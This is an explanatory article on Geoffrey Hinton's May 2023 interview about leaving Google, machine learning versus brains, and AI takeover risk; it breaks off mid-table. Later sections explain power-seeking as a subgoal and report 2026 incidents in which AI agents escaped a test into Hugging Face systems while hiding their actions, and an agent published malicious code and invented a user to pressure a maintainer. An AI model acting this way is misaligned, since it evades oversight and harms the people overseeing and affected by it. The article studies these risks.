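# Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 interview on Amanpour and Company

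## The interview and Hinton's departure from Google

On 9 May 2023, the American television programme *Amanpour and Company* broadcast an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies much of today's artificial intelligence. News that he was leaving Google had come out eight days earlier. In the interview, Hinton explained why he had begun to think that computers might learn better than brains do, and why he feared that machines more intelligent than people would take control.

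Hari Sreenivasan conducted the interview. Christiane Amanpour, the programme's main presenter, introduced the segment from London and handed over to him. PBS's transcript, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), attributes every question to Sreenivasan, but the video captions label him only "Reporter", which makes it easy to credit the wrong person.

PBS, the American public broadcaster, and the New York station WNET launched Amanpour and Company with CNN in September 2018. The Hinton interview lasts 17 minutes and 54 seconds in an episode of 55 minutes and 23 seconds, according to the PBS listing (2023). Earlier in the episode, Amanpour spoke to Ilya Ponomarev, a former member of the Russian parliament who now opposes Vladimir Putin, and then to an activist and a lawyer from a group of older Swiss women who had taken their government to court over climate change.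 Hinton was the last guest.

Hinton started working on neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, according to Prakash (2023) in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, and continued through years when most of the field had given up on them. He joined the University of Toronto in 1987. His 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the procedure used to train most neural networks today. In 2012 he and two of his Toronto students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a network that won the best-known contest in image recognition. Google bought their small company the next year for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google for a decade, part-time according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.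 In 2024, after the interview, he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. A unit takes the numbers that arrive from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the total. Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out more or less random, so an untrained network gives bad answers. Backpropagation then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the answer less wrong, and the training program moves the weight a little in that direction. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned. Hinton compares them with the connections between brain cells, and much of what he told Sreenivasan rests on that comparison.

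A large language model is a neural network that learns from text by this method. It takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training adjusts the weights so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls that in 1983 he and most people in AI assumed that humans would have to build the link between words and their meanings into the machine. Today's models start with nothing like a dictionary, and nobody gives them one later.

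OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made such models famous, in November 2022, and it had 100 million monthly users within two months. Google launched a competitor, Bard, in March 2023. Hinton also mentions PaLM, an earlier Google model that impressed him by explaining jokes. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and "existential threat" to mean the chance that AI becomes more intelligent than people and takes over from them. Hinton mentions human extinction as one possible outcome, but his definition would also be met if people survived under the control of machines.

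### Why he left

Sreenivasan asked what Hinton could say now that he could not have said a few months before. "Not much, really," Hinton answered. He said that employees who speak to the media should consider how their words will affect their company, and he thought it not quite honest to take its money and ignore its interests. Since Google no longer paid him, he did not have to think about what was good for it. He added that Google had behaved responsibly, and that people would find his praise more credible now that he had left.

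A few days earlier, Hinton had given a fuller account to the British magazine *The Spectator*. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) reports that he called his reasons "complicated" and put his age first. At 75, he was finding technical work harder because it requires a memory for fine detail. His second reason was that he wanted to praise Google from outside the company, and his third was self-censorship. He also told the BBC that it was time to retire (*AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*). Age did not come up in the interview with Sreenivasan, so viewers heard only his reasons of principle, although his decision was partly an ordinary retirement.

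Hinton also told Lazarus that he called Google responsible because it had long possessed chatbots but had chosen not to release them. He said that once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft, Google had no choice but to release its own. By the time of the interview, Google had therefore already abandoned the restraint he was praising.

Some of the press reported Hinton's departure as a protest against Google. Cade Metz broke the news in the *New York Times* on 1 May. Hinton wrote on Twitter the same day that Metz had implied he left in order to criticise Google, but that he had actually left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) printed the message in full. Eight days later, Hinton told Sreenivasan that the idea that he left because Google was doing bad things was "more or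 less the opposite of the truth".

His correction concerned Google's conduct. He did not dispute that he had resigned to warn people, and he often described that warning in dramatic terms himself. On 2 May he told Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". At a conference the next day he said that he was "sounding the alarm", as MIT Sloan reported. In the full transcript from PBS (2023), Amanpour's opening trailer promised a talk about "quitting Google to sound the alarm", and her introduction said that he had quit to speak freely and raise awareness of the risks. Both descriptions are fair to him. "Whistleblower", which GZERO Media (2025) was still calling him in December 2025, fits less well, because a whistleblower normally exposes something that an employer has hidden and Hinton exposed nothing about Google.

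Google had not kept him quiet about the largest risk either. In a CBS interview published in March 2023, while he still worked there, he was asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He would not give a number but called it "not inconceivable", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* (2023). That supports his "not much, really", but one of his answers on CNN complicates it. Tapper said that the researcher Timnit Gebru had been "forced out of Google" for voicing her concerns about AI, and asked whether Hinton wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more. Hinton replied that it is easier to voice concerns if you leave first, and that their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his. If Tapper's description is right, Google was less tolerant of some internal critics than Hinton's praise suggests, a point Sreenivasan did not raise.

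His answers about regret also varied. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it. He gave Lazarus the same excuse but said that he did not really have regrets, because the decision to work on AI had been wise at the time. When Sreenivasan invited him to look back on his work, he talked only about the future.

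### The other interviews of May 2023

By 9 May Hinton had been giving interviews for more than a week. He spoke to the BBC on the day the news broke, to CNN on 2 May, and to Reuters and the *PBS NewsHour* on 5 May. He repeated much of what he had said in these interviews when he spoke to Sreenivasan. He had already said that China, America and Europe share an interest in preventing a takeover by machines, as they had in preventing nuclear war, and had explained why he did not sign the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

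Sreenivasan's interview was more than twice as long as the *NewsHour* conversation, which lasted 8 minutes and 26 seconds, according to PBS NewsHour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023). Hinton used the extra time to give three reasons for his change of mind about computers and brains, and to argue at some length that chatbots understand and think. He also proposed that governments punish unlabelled AI fakes as they punish counterfeit money, an idea he did not raise on CNN or the *NewsHour*.

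The interview omits an important step in Hinton's argument, the reason a machine might try to take control. Sreenivasan did not ask about it, and Hinton did not raise it. On the *NewsHour*, in the transcript by Bennett and Cuevas, Geoff Bennett asked why an AI would want to manipulate people at all. Hinton answered that a machine with almost any goal would find that goal easier to reach with more power. He had made the same argument to Lazarus. A viewer who saw only the Sreenivasan interview would have heard that machines may become more intelligent than people and may take control, but not why the first might lead to the second.

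### The comparison with climate change

Amanpour introduced Hinton as someone who believed that the threat of AI "might be even more urgent than climate change". He made no such comparison in the interview. Climate came up only among the benefits of AI, which he expected to help design solar cells and study the climate.

The remark very probably goes back to his conversation with Reuters four days earlier. In Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), Hinton said that he would not like to devalue climate change, which was "a huge risk too", but that AI "might end up being more urgent". He explained that everyone knows the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, and that things will eventually be all right if people do that, but that it was not at all clear what to do about AI. He did not claim that AI would do more damage. The contrast is weaker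 than it sounds, because a known remedy helps only if governments apply it. The Swiss women who had appeared earlier in the programme were in court because they believed their government had not done so.

Hinton's remark lost some of its qualifications as others repeated it. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, changed "more urgent" to "bigger" in the headline and wrote that climate change "doesn't compare to A.I." Amanpour's introduction stayed close to Hinton's words and kept the "might". Her trailer, which came straight after a preview of the climate item, was less exact. In it she asked whether AI was "an even greater threat to our existence" and answered that the godfather of AI says it is.

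### The order of topics and the errors in the transcript

Well over a third of what Hinton says comes before any mention of danger. He first describes how his view of computers and brains changed, then what chatbots do when they predict text, and then why he is confident that they think. Sreenivasan raises the dangers by asking about robots, factory workers and office workers. Hinton replies that he has mainly been talking about the existential threat, discusses jobs in a few sentences, and moves on to fake videos, voices and images. When Sreenivasan says the genie seems to be out of the bottle, Hinton asks which genie he means, answers briefly about fake news and elections, and returns to superintelligence as "the main thing". They then discuss his departure from Google, who should write the rules, the pause letter and his view of the future.

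Hinton speaks roughly 2,460 words in the transcript, of which about 340 (14 percent) concern fakes and about 50 (2 percent) concern jobs. The proportions reflect what he wanted to talk about, and he called the other threats "also severe".

People who quote the interview usually need the PBS transcript, which contains errors that change the meaning. The video's captions, which PBS also publishes with the standalone clip, are a separate transcription that corrects some of these errors and introduces others.

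| Passage | Transcript | Captions | What Hinton most likely said |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ChatGPT has a trillion of | "collection strengths" | "connection strengths" | connection strengths |
| Its storage compared with the brain's | "100 as much" | "100th as much" | a hundredth as much |
| PaLM and jokes | "could explain my jokes were funny" | "couldn't explain why jokes were funny" | could explain why jokes were funny |
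| Penalty for an unlabelled AI video | "jail for 10 years" | "serious consequences" | ten years in jail |
| How far ahead anyone can see | "about five years" | "about 100 years" | about five years |

The storage figure matters most because a reader who takes "100 as much" to mean a hundred times as much will think that ChatGPT has far more storage capacity than a brain, when Hinton's argument depends on its having far less. He gives the model about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, so the phrase must mean a hundredth as much.

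The captions contradict themselves on PaLM, because in the next lines Hinton is shocked that the system knew why the jokes were funny. Lazarus also reports him saying that it could explain a joke. The prison term is probably missing because the captions shorten many of his sentences. The captioner seems to have changed five years to 100 by mistakenly repeating the number from Hinton's comparison of prediction to looking into fog, where a person sees clearly for 100 yards and then hits a wall.

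## Why Hinton thought digital intelligence learns better than the brain

Hinton told Sreenivasan that for about 50 years he had assumed the way to build better machines was to make them more like brains. He was still working on that assumption in late 2022, when he presented the Forward-Forward algorithm as a substitute for backpropagation, which sends error signals backwards through a network. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), he wanted a substitute because nobody has convincing evidence that the cortex does this. Forward-Forward has no backward pass. The network processes real data and then fake data, and each layer adjusts its own weights so that its units respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the fake. Hinton found that it learned somewhat more slowly than backpropagation and did slightly worse on small test problems. Half a year later he was saying that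 the method computers use might be better than the brain's.

Hinton gave three reasons for changing his mind. PaLM could explain why jokes were funny. Chatbots held thousands of times more knowledge than any person, with about a hundredth as many connections. And identical copies of a model can pool what they learn, which brains cannot do.

Hinton used all of these to argue that digital intelligence learns better than the brain, but "learns better" could mean storing more knowledge in each connection, needing fewer examples, or passing on what has been learned more quickly. The models of 2023 stored much more knowledge per connection than people do and shared it much faster, but they needed far more examples to learn. The joke test does not measure any of these three things.

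### The joke test

Hinton said he used jokes as a "litmus test" of whether a system understood what was going on. Google had advertised PaLM's ability to explain jokes when it announced the model, which has 540 billion weights, in April 2022. In one example, which The Decoder described at the time, Google hires an eloquent whale for the team that builds its AI chips, and the whale shows them how to communicate between two pods. PaLM explained the double meaning of "pod", which is a group of whales and also Google's name for a cluster of those chips.

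Google's researchers gave PaLM two well-known jokes with explanations, then tested it on jokes they had written themselves, according to their paper. PaLM could not simply have repeated an explanation from its training text, so Hinton had some reason to be impressed. But the whale joke is a pun, and puns are fairly easy to explain. According to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), explaining a pun mostly takes knowledge of word meanings and some common sense, while explaining a topical joke may require knowing about a news story or a celebrity.

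Models can also do well at detecting puns without understanding them. In *Pun Unintended* (2025), models averaged over 83 percent accuracy at detecting puns in existing collections. Their accuracy dropped by 15 percent on new examples built from phrasings common in English puns, and by 50 percent on sentences altered slightly so that they only resembled puns. The models had apparently relied on similarity to familiar puns. Later models may do better, but a system can evidently pass Hinton's test on familiar material and fail it on something slightly different.

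Even a perfect score at explaining jokes would be little evidence of how well PaLM learns, because a child who can explain a joke has encountered only a tiny fraction as much text.

### Knowledge per connection

Hinton's most quantitative reason compared how much knowledge a chatbot and a brain store in their connections. If the chatbot holds "thousands of times" as much, meaning at least one thousand, with a hundredth of the connections, then each of its connections holds on average at least 100,000 times as much knowledge as one of the brain's. He concluded that the chatbot must have "a better way of getting information into the connections".

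Hinton's figure of a trillion weights was an estimate. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) calls GPT-4's size of over a trillion weights a rumour, and Li (2026) notes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the leading companies still do not publish such figures. But even if the estimate were a few times too high or too low, the error would hardly matter next to a factor of 100,000.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much information a single weight can hold. They trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Using twice as many digits for each weight barely raised the figure.

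The numbers for synapses are surprisingly similar. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) compared pairs of rat brain synapses that join the same two nerve fibres. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The differences were so small that a synapse could have about 26 distinguishable strengths, equivalent to 4.7 bits. A more recent estimate, in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, is 1.9 to 3.4 bits.

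These figures do not show that a synapse is equivalent to a weight. Morris and colleagues measured how much information training had stored in the weights, whereas Bartol and colleagues estimated how much a synapse could store. A synapse also transmits unreliably, and it strengthens or weakens briefly during bursts of activity, which a fixed number cannot represent.

One explanation for why people know so little per connection, even if a synapse can store about as much as a weight, is that they take in very little information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Someone who absorbed information at this rate day and night for 100 years would take in about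 30 billion bits, or less than 4 gigabytes, while the brain's synapses could hold around 50 terabytes.

That lifetime's intake comes to about 0.0003 bits per synapse. A model that stores 3.6 bits per weight therefore holds about 12,000 times as much per connection, even if the person never forgets anything. Most of Hinton's gap would appear even if the brain had a perfect learning rule, because the brain cannot store facts that never reach it. Zheng and Meister add that the brain has so much spare capacity that it could manage with a very inefficient rule. Hinton may therefore still be right that the brain's rule is worse, but his comparison cannot settle whether it is.

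According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the figure of 10 bits per second holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they believe uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system. If they are right, Hinton's comparison has a different flaw. Many of the 100 trillion connections would be doing work that no chatbot does, such as keeping a person upright, so he should have left them out.

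Digital systems have not widened their lead in this respect. Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure, such as what field a little-known computer scientist works in. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. By contrast, newer models can now match the reasoning ability of much larger, older ones.

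### Learning from fewer examples

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) reports that a child hears or reads 10 million to 100 million words during early development, while developers often train modern models on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares Meta's Llama 3, which learned from about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a 13-year-old who has encountered about 100 million words. That is 150,000 tokens for each of the child's words. If the model knew 5,000 times as much as the child, it would still have learned only a thirtieth as much per token as the child learned per word.

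Some researchers have tried training models on the kind and amount of language a child hears. Feng and colleagues used about 2.8 million tokens of transcripts from recordings in the homes of 20 families with children aged 6 to 36 months. Their models had to pick the better of two sentences, so guessing would score 50 percent. One standard model scored 67 percent on grammar and 50 percent on basic knowledge of the world. The test was hard because the transcripts cover only part of what a child hears. But Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, reviewed similar projects with up to 100 million words and found that those models generally fell short of people on grammar too, even though most went through their text several times.

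Counting words exaggerates the child's efficiency, because children also see, touch and move, and evolution has prepared their brains for the task. Fortune (2023) reported another reply from Hinton a few days before the interview with Sreenivasan. He said that a system like GPT-4 learns new things very quickly once it has been trained, much as a physicist grasps a new experimental result faster than a school student does. A trained chatbot can often pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions, but this does not change its weights, and the ability is gone in the next conversation unless someone supplies the examples again. This kind of learning is therefore weak evidence that backpropagation, which does change the weights, is better than whatever the brain uses.

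### Pooling between copies

Hinton's strongest reason was weight sharing, which he illustrated with 10,000 copies of one model running on different machines. The copies start with the same weights. In each round of training, every copy processes different text and uses backpropagation to find out how its weights should change. The copies then share their proposed changes and all apply the average, so they stay identical and each learns from text that only the others processed.

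People cannot share knowledge by copying connection strengths because no two brains have the same wiring. Later in 2023, Hinton told Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker*, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, that knowing the strengths of another person's synapses would not help him. He had earlier thought about machines with the same limitation, an idea he called "mortal computation", and the Forward-Forward algorithm was part of that thinking. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains that the knowledge in such a machine disappears when its hardware fails. The brain's advantage is that it uses less power. Hinton told *PBS NewsHour* that it uses 30 watts, while training a digital model takes about a megawatt.

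Hinton told Sreenivasan that digital copies can exchange "trillions of bits a second", while people can exchange only "hundreds of bits a second via sentences". A trillion weights stored in a common 16-bit format take up 16 trillion bits. Sending them would take a machine 16 seconds at a trillion bits a second, and a person about 1,700 years at 300 bits a second.

Hinton overestimated how quickly people convey information through speech. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared recordings of native speakers reading short texts aloud in 17 languages. They multiplied the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable, which is lower when the previous syllable makes it easy to guess. Every language conveyed roughly 39 bits per second, because the faster languages carry less information per syllable (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent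 speech rates*, 2019). In *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024), Bergey and DeDeo used a language model to estimate how predictable each word in ordinary English conversation was from roughly the preceding half-minute of talk, and got an even lower figure of 13 bits per second.

The figure of 16 trillion bits, however, overstates how much knowledge the machines can share. If each weight holds only 3.6 bits of knowledge, a trillion weights hold 3.6 trillion bits.

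| Rate of speech | Time for 16 trillion bits | Time for 3.6 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| 300 bits per second (Hinton's "hundreds") | 1,700 years | 380 years |
| 39 bits per second (Coupé and colleagues) | 13,000 years | 2,900 years |
| 13 bits per second (Bergey and DeDeo) | 39,000 years | 8,800 years |

The correction for speech is larger than the correction for weights, so Hinton's case is stronger than he made it. But bits don't measure value. One sentence can save an expert years of work, and a book can teach millions of people at once.

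Weight sharing also does not show that the brain has a worse learning algorithm, although Hinton introduced it to support that claim. The 10,000 copies learn faster because they divide the work, but they learn roughly what a single copy would learn from the same text if it had enough time. The chatbots of 2023 also did not pool information from their conversations with users. Developers fixed the weights before release, and a conversation could affect them only if the company later used it in another round of training. Unlike teaching in a school, copying the weights did spread each improvement to every user immediately.

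Hinton had already described the 10,000 copies to Brooke Gladstone in January 2023, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, and agreed with her that it was as if computers were telepathic. When she asked what worried him, he talked about autonomous weapons. By May he was citing the copies as a reason to fear that machines would take over.

### Autocomplete and understanding

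Sreenivasan mentioned that some people describe chatbots as a kind of autocomplete. Hinton accepted the description but said that to do autocomplete really well, "you need to understand what somebody is saying". He had given Gladstone an example in which ChatGPT is asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, and writes that socks have inalienable rights from their manufacturer. Hinton argued that to choose the word "manufacturer", ChatGPT had to work out that a manufacturer is to socks what God is to people.

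The best-known statement of the opposite view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. It was at the centre of the dispute that ended Gebru's time at Google. The paper argues that a language model strings words together according to how often they appeared together in its training text, without reference to what they mean, and that readers find meaning in the result because they are used to fluent language coming from people who mean something by it.

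Both sides accept that the model learns from statistics about text, but they disagree about whether such statistics can ever amount to understanding. Hinton's argument is strongest for predictions that can't be made with a shortcut. The pun experiments suggest that models take shortcuts when they can, so accurate prediction is evidence of understanding but not proof.

Hinton used an example about cats and dogs to show how a network might understand something without logic. He asked Sreenivasan to suppose that either all cats are female and all dogs male, or the other way round. Neither is true, but he thought most people would find the first more natural. In his explanation, the brain represents each idea by a large pattern of activity, and the pattern for "cat" is more like the pattern for "woman" than the pattern for "man". A language model similarly turns each word into a long list of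 numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. Comparing the lists gives an answer without any chain of reasoning.

This explains well how an intuition could arise in a machine. It does little to refute Bender and her co-authors, because the link between cats and women is a stereotype that a model could absorb from people's writing without knowing anything about cats. Their paper warned about this kind of learning.

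In his other example, which is easier to test, a chatbot keeps telling him about Beyoncé, and he realises that it thinks he is a teenage girl. Hinton insisted that "thinks" has its ordinary meaning here. For *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of assumption inside an open chatbot from Meta. They trained simple classifiers on the chatbot's internal activity during conversations, and the classifiers could identify the user's age, gender, education and social class from that activity alone. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different user, the chatbot's answers changed to suit that user.

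So Hinton was right that a chatbot can contain a representation of the user that affects what it writes. That is much of what people mean when they say someone thinks something. The experiment does not show that the chatbot is aware of its assumption.

When Sreenivasan brought up consciousness, Hinton replied that sentience "just clouds the issue" and that people who are sure chatbots lack it cannot say what they mean by it. Leaving it out was reasonable, since a machine could become more capable than people and threaten their control whether or not it feels anything. But Hinton did not define "understand" or "think" for Sreenivasan either. When Gladstone had earlier asked him to define thinking, he cited the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's, and called it "basically correct". He later became more willing to discuss machine consciousness,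 and by October 2025, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), he believed that AI might already be conscious.

### From intuition to proofs

Hinton told Sreenivasan that "these big models are really models of human intuition". He had told Gladstone that chatbots were not so good at explicit reasoning, and that people were not either. This was a fair description of chatbots in early 2023. They usually began answering immediately, and if the first words took a wrong approach, the rest of the answer tended to continue it.

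In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out many intermediate steps before answering. The same kind of network still predicts each word, but it can now use its earlier text as working notes, try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Hinton had contrasted neural networks with old-fashioned AI, which derived new sentences from old ones by applying rules. Reasoning models also derive new sentences from old ones, but without hand-written rules. He was right that intuition could come first, and explicit reasoning followed within a year and a half of the interview.

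In July 2025, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems. They had to write complete proofs, which intuition may suggest how to find but which also require each step to follow logically from what came before.

The Olympiad problems were new, so the models could not have copied the answers from their training text. By late 2026 AI systems had also proved well-known conjectures that had no existing proof to copy. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model only repeats what it has read. A defender of the parrot comparison could still answer that mathematics is unusual, because a machine can get it right by handling symbols correctly, regardless of what it knows about the world.

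## Whether people can keep control of more intelligent machines

Machines could learn better than brains and still do what people ask. Hinton did not tell Sreenivasan why the machines might take control instead or how likely that was, but he has addressed both questions elsewhere.

### Why a machine might take control

Hinton told the *NewsHour* that power helps with almost any goal. A machine might therefore seek power as a subgoal, a step towards what someone asked it to do, just as a person flying to Europe first has to get to an airport. It could do so without hating people or enjoying ruling them.

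*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example Hinton gave *The Atlantic* in September 2026. Someone tells an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent concludes that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one realises that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in. The crudest disaster therefore becomes less likely as the machine gets more intelligent. But a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too, and Hinton said present systems mainly aim "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He thought even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control, simply because that is how to get things done.

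Yann LeCun, who once worked under Hinton and shared the Turing Award with him, thinks this fear is misplaced. In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because evolution gave humans both. They saw no reason for a machine that did not evolve among rivals to have this drive. According to a transcript by The Singju Post, Hinton told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that LeCun believes people will stay in control of these systems because they build them and will make them obedient.

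LeCun's point about evolution answers the fear that a machine will want power for its own sake, as film villains do, but a machine may still seek power as a means to another goal. Hinton accepts LeCun's premise. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) quotes him as saying at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. LeCun concludes that an intelligent machine need not want to rule, while Hinton concludes that it need not care about people. Both conclusions can be true, and the two men's disagreement is over whether developers can reliably give a machine the goals they intend.

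Companies currently rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In Toronto, Hinton and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, called it a temporary band-aid. The method rewards answers people like, which a model can produce without having the intended goal. The ratings also become less useful once raters can no longer follow what the model has done.

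Events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt LeCun's confidence. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hinton pointed out that the agents had worked together and hidden their actions from the researchers. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude published malicious code and invented a second user to pressure the software's maintainer. Christiano said the agent "ran into humans as an obstacle".

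This behavior fits the subgoal argument, but both tests involved hacking from the start, and neither account describes an agent that sought power beyond its task. LeCun could also reply that language models are a poor design, as he has long held, and that they should be replaced with systems that have fixed limits on how they may pursue a goal. Nobody has yet built such a system that is advanced enough to settle the argument.

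### Ten to twenty percent

*‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton later put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent over the coming decades. The existential threat as he defined it in the interview does not require extinction, so its probability must be higher.

Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked the figure on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast in September 2026. He said "all of his predictions have been wrong" and called the estimate "not grounded on science". Hinton answered in the *Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. He added that people had recently dismissed rogue agents that communicate with each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

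Huang's first charge is an exaggeration. Hinton has been wrong about timing, and he admitted to Sreenivasan that AI for reading medical scans was arriving "slightly slower than I expected". But he worked on neural networks for decades when most of his field thought they would fail.

The second charge is fairer. No machine has ever taken over, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate, and Hinton has not published a model that yields 10 or 20 percent. He told Bartlett that the probabilities are very hard to estimate, and that both LeCun's confidence and Eliezer Yudkowsky's certainty that superintelligence will kill everyone are extreme. The bus analogy shows why a 10 percent risk would be unacceptable, but Huang could grant that and still believe the true risk is one in a million. The exact number matters little within a wide range, though, since few people would board at 1 percent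 either. In practice the two men are closer than they sound, because Huang told Klein that AI companies should not release models they cannot control.

### The pause letter

Hinton told Sreenivasan that nobody could stop AI because it would be too useful for reading scans, designing materials and predicting floods. He had not signed the pause letter because he thought it "completely unrealistic", though he said it might have been a sensible way to get media attention.

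Hinton was right that no leading company would pause. His reason was weaker, because the letter called only for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Most of the uses he listed depend on specialised programs that the pause would not have affected. Governments also routinely delay useful things, such as new medicines.

Competition is a better explanation, and Hinton had given it to CNN a week earlier. He said that if the United States stopped, "China wouldn't" (Fortune, 2023). By November 2026 he no longer found this a persuasive reason to carry on. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that he doubts Anthropic's argument that it should press ahead in case China gets there first, and places him in the "slow it down, fast" camp. Anthropic had also called for slower development of the most advanced models,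 and OpenAI and SpaceX had backed the call.

### Companies or governments

If development continued, Hinton wanted the developers to run "lots of little experiments" on their systems before they lost control of them. Sreenivasan asked whether companies would be better placed than governments or third parties to write the rules. Hinton said yes, except for rules such as those requiring labels on AI-generated material. He did not want to leave the matter to philosophers, because anyone who has written a program knows how quickly a test can expose a mistaken idea.

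This is a good argument about who can acquire the knowledge, because only people with access to the strongest models can experiment on them. It does not follow that the same people should decide whether the results are good enough, since a company that finds a danger then has to delay its own product. Hinton later made this objection himself. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he said in March 2026 that the companies were thinking about short-term profits and not about where AI would end up.

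The advice also depends on the experiments staying small. The Hugging Face intrusion was an accident that happened during a company's own test. In late September OpenAI disclosed further intrusions, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. An independent researcher, Ajeya Cotra, worked out what had happened at Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026) in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

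Learning from experiments also requires surviving the mistakes, so Hinton's empirical method works best on systems less capable than people, which worry him least. He told the *Guardian* that "you don't get a second chance" with a more capable system, and tests on the less capable ones may give little warning of what it would do.

### Half the money

Hinton told Sreenivasan that, at a rough guess, 99 percent of the money went into developing AI and 1 percent into addressing its dangers, and that the split "should be more like 50-50". The nearest measurement is a 2024 count of papers by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, which found that about 2 percent of AI research published from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. That is close to his guess, but it measures papers instead of spending and leaves out unpublished work inside companies, where most of the money is.

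Nobody could measure the split precisely, because the two categories overlap. For example, training on human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to give harmful answers and also makes it a better product. A company could therefore get much closer to 50-50 by relabelling its existing budgets.

Taken literally, the proposal would require an enormous amount of money. Kennedy reports that Anthropic alone has committed $1 trillion to infrastructure, and no one has a plan for spending another trillion on safety. The proposal makes more sense if it is applied to researchers' time or computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence, but it dissolved the team in May 2024. Hinton later asked for less. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), he, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked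 companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

### The Cold War comparison

Hinton was most hopeful about cooperation. He expected that "we will get collaboration between all the companies and all the countries" because no government wants machines to take over, just as none wanted a nuclear war.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated by setting up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and later signing treaties limiting their weapons. They also kept building warheads, and the world's stockpile reached roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. A nuclear arms race can go on for decades without a war, but an AI race may itself cause disaster, because each more capable system is another chance to lose control.

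Two countries can both dread a takeover and still race towards one. Suppose that a takeover would cost each country 100 points, that winning the race is worth 30 points and losing it costs 30, and that each country that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeover. The numbers are invented, but they give these expected results:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −40, B +20 |
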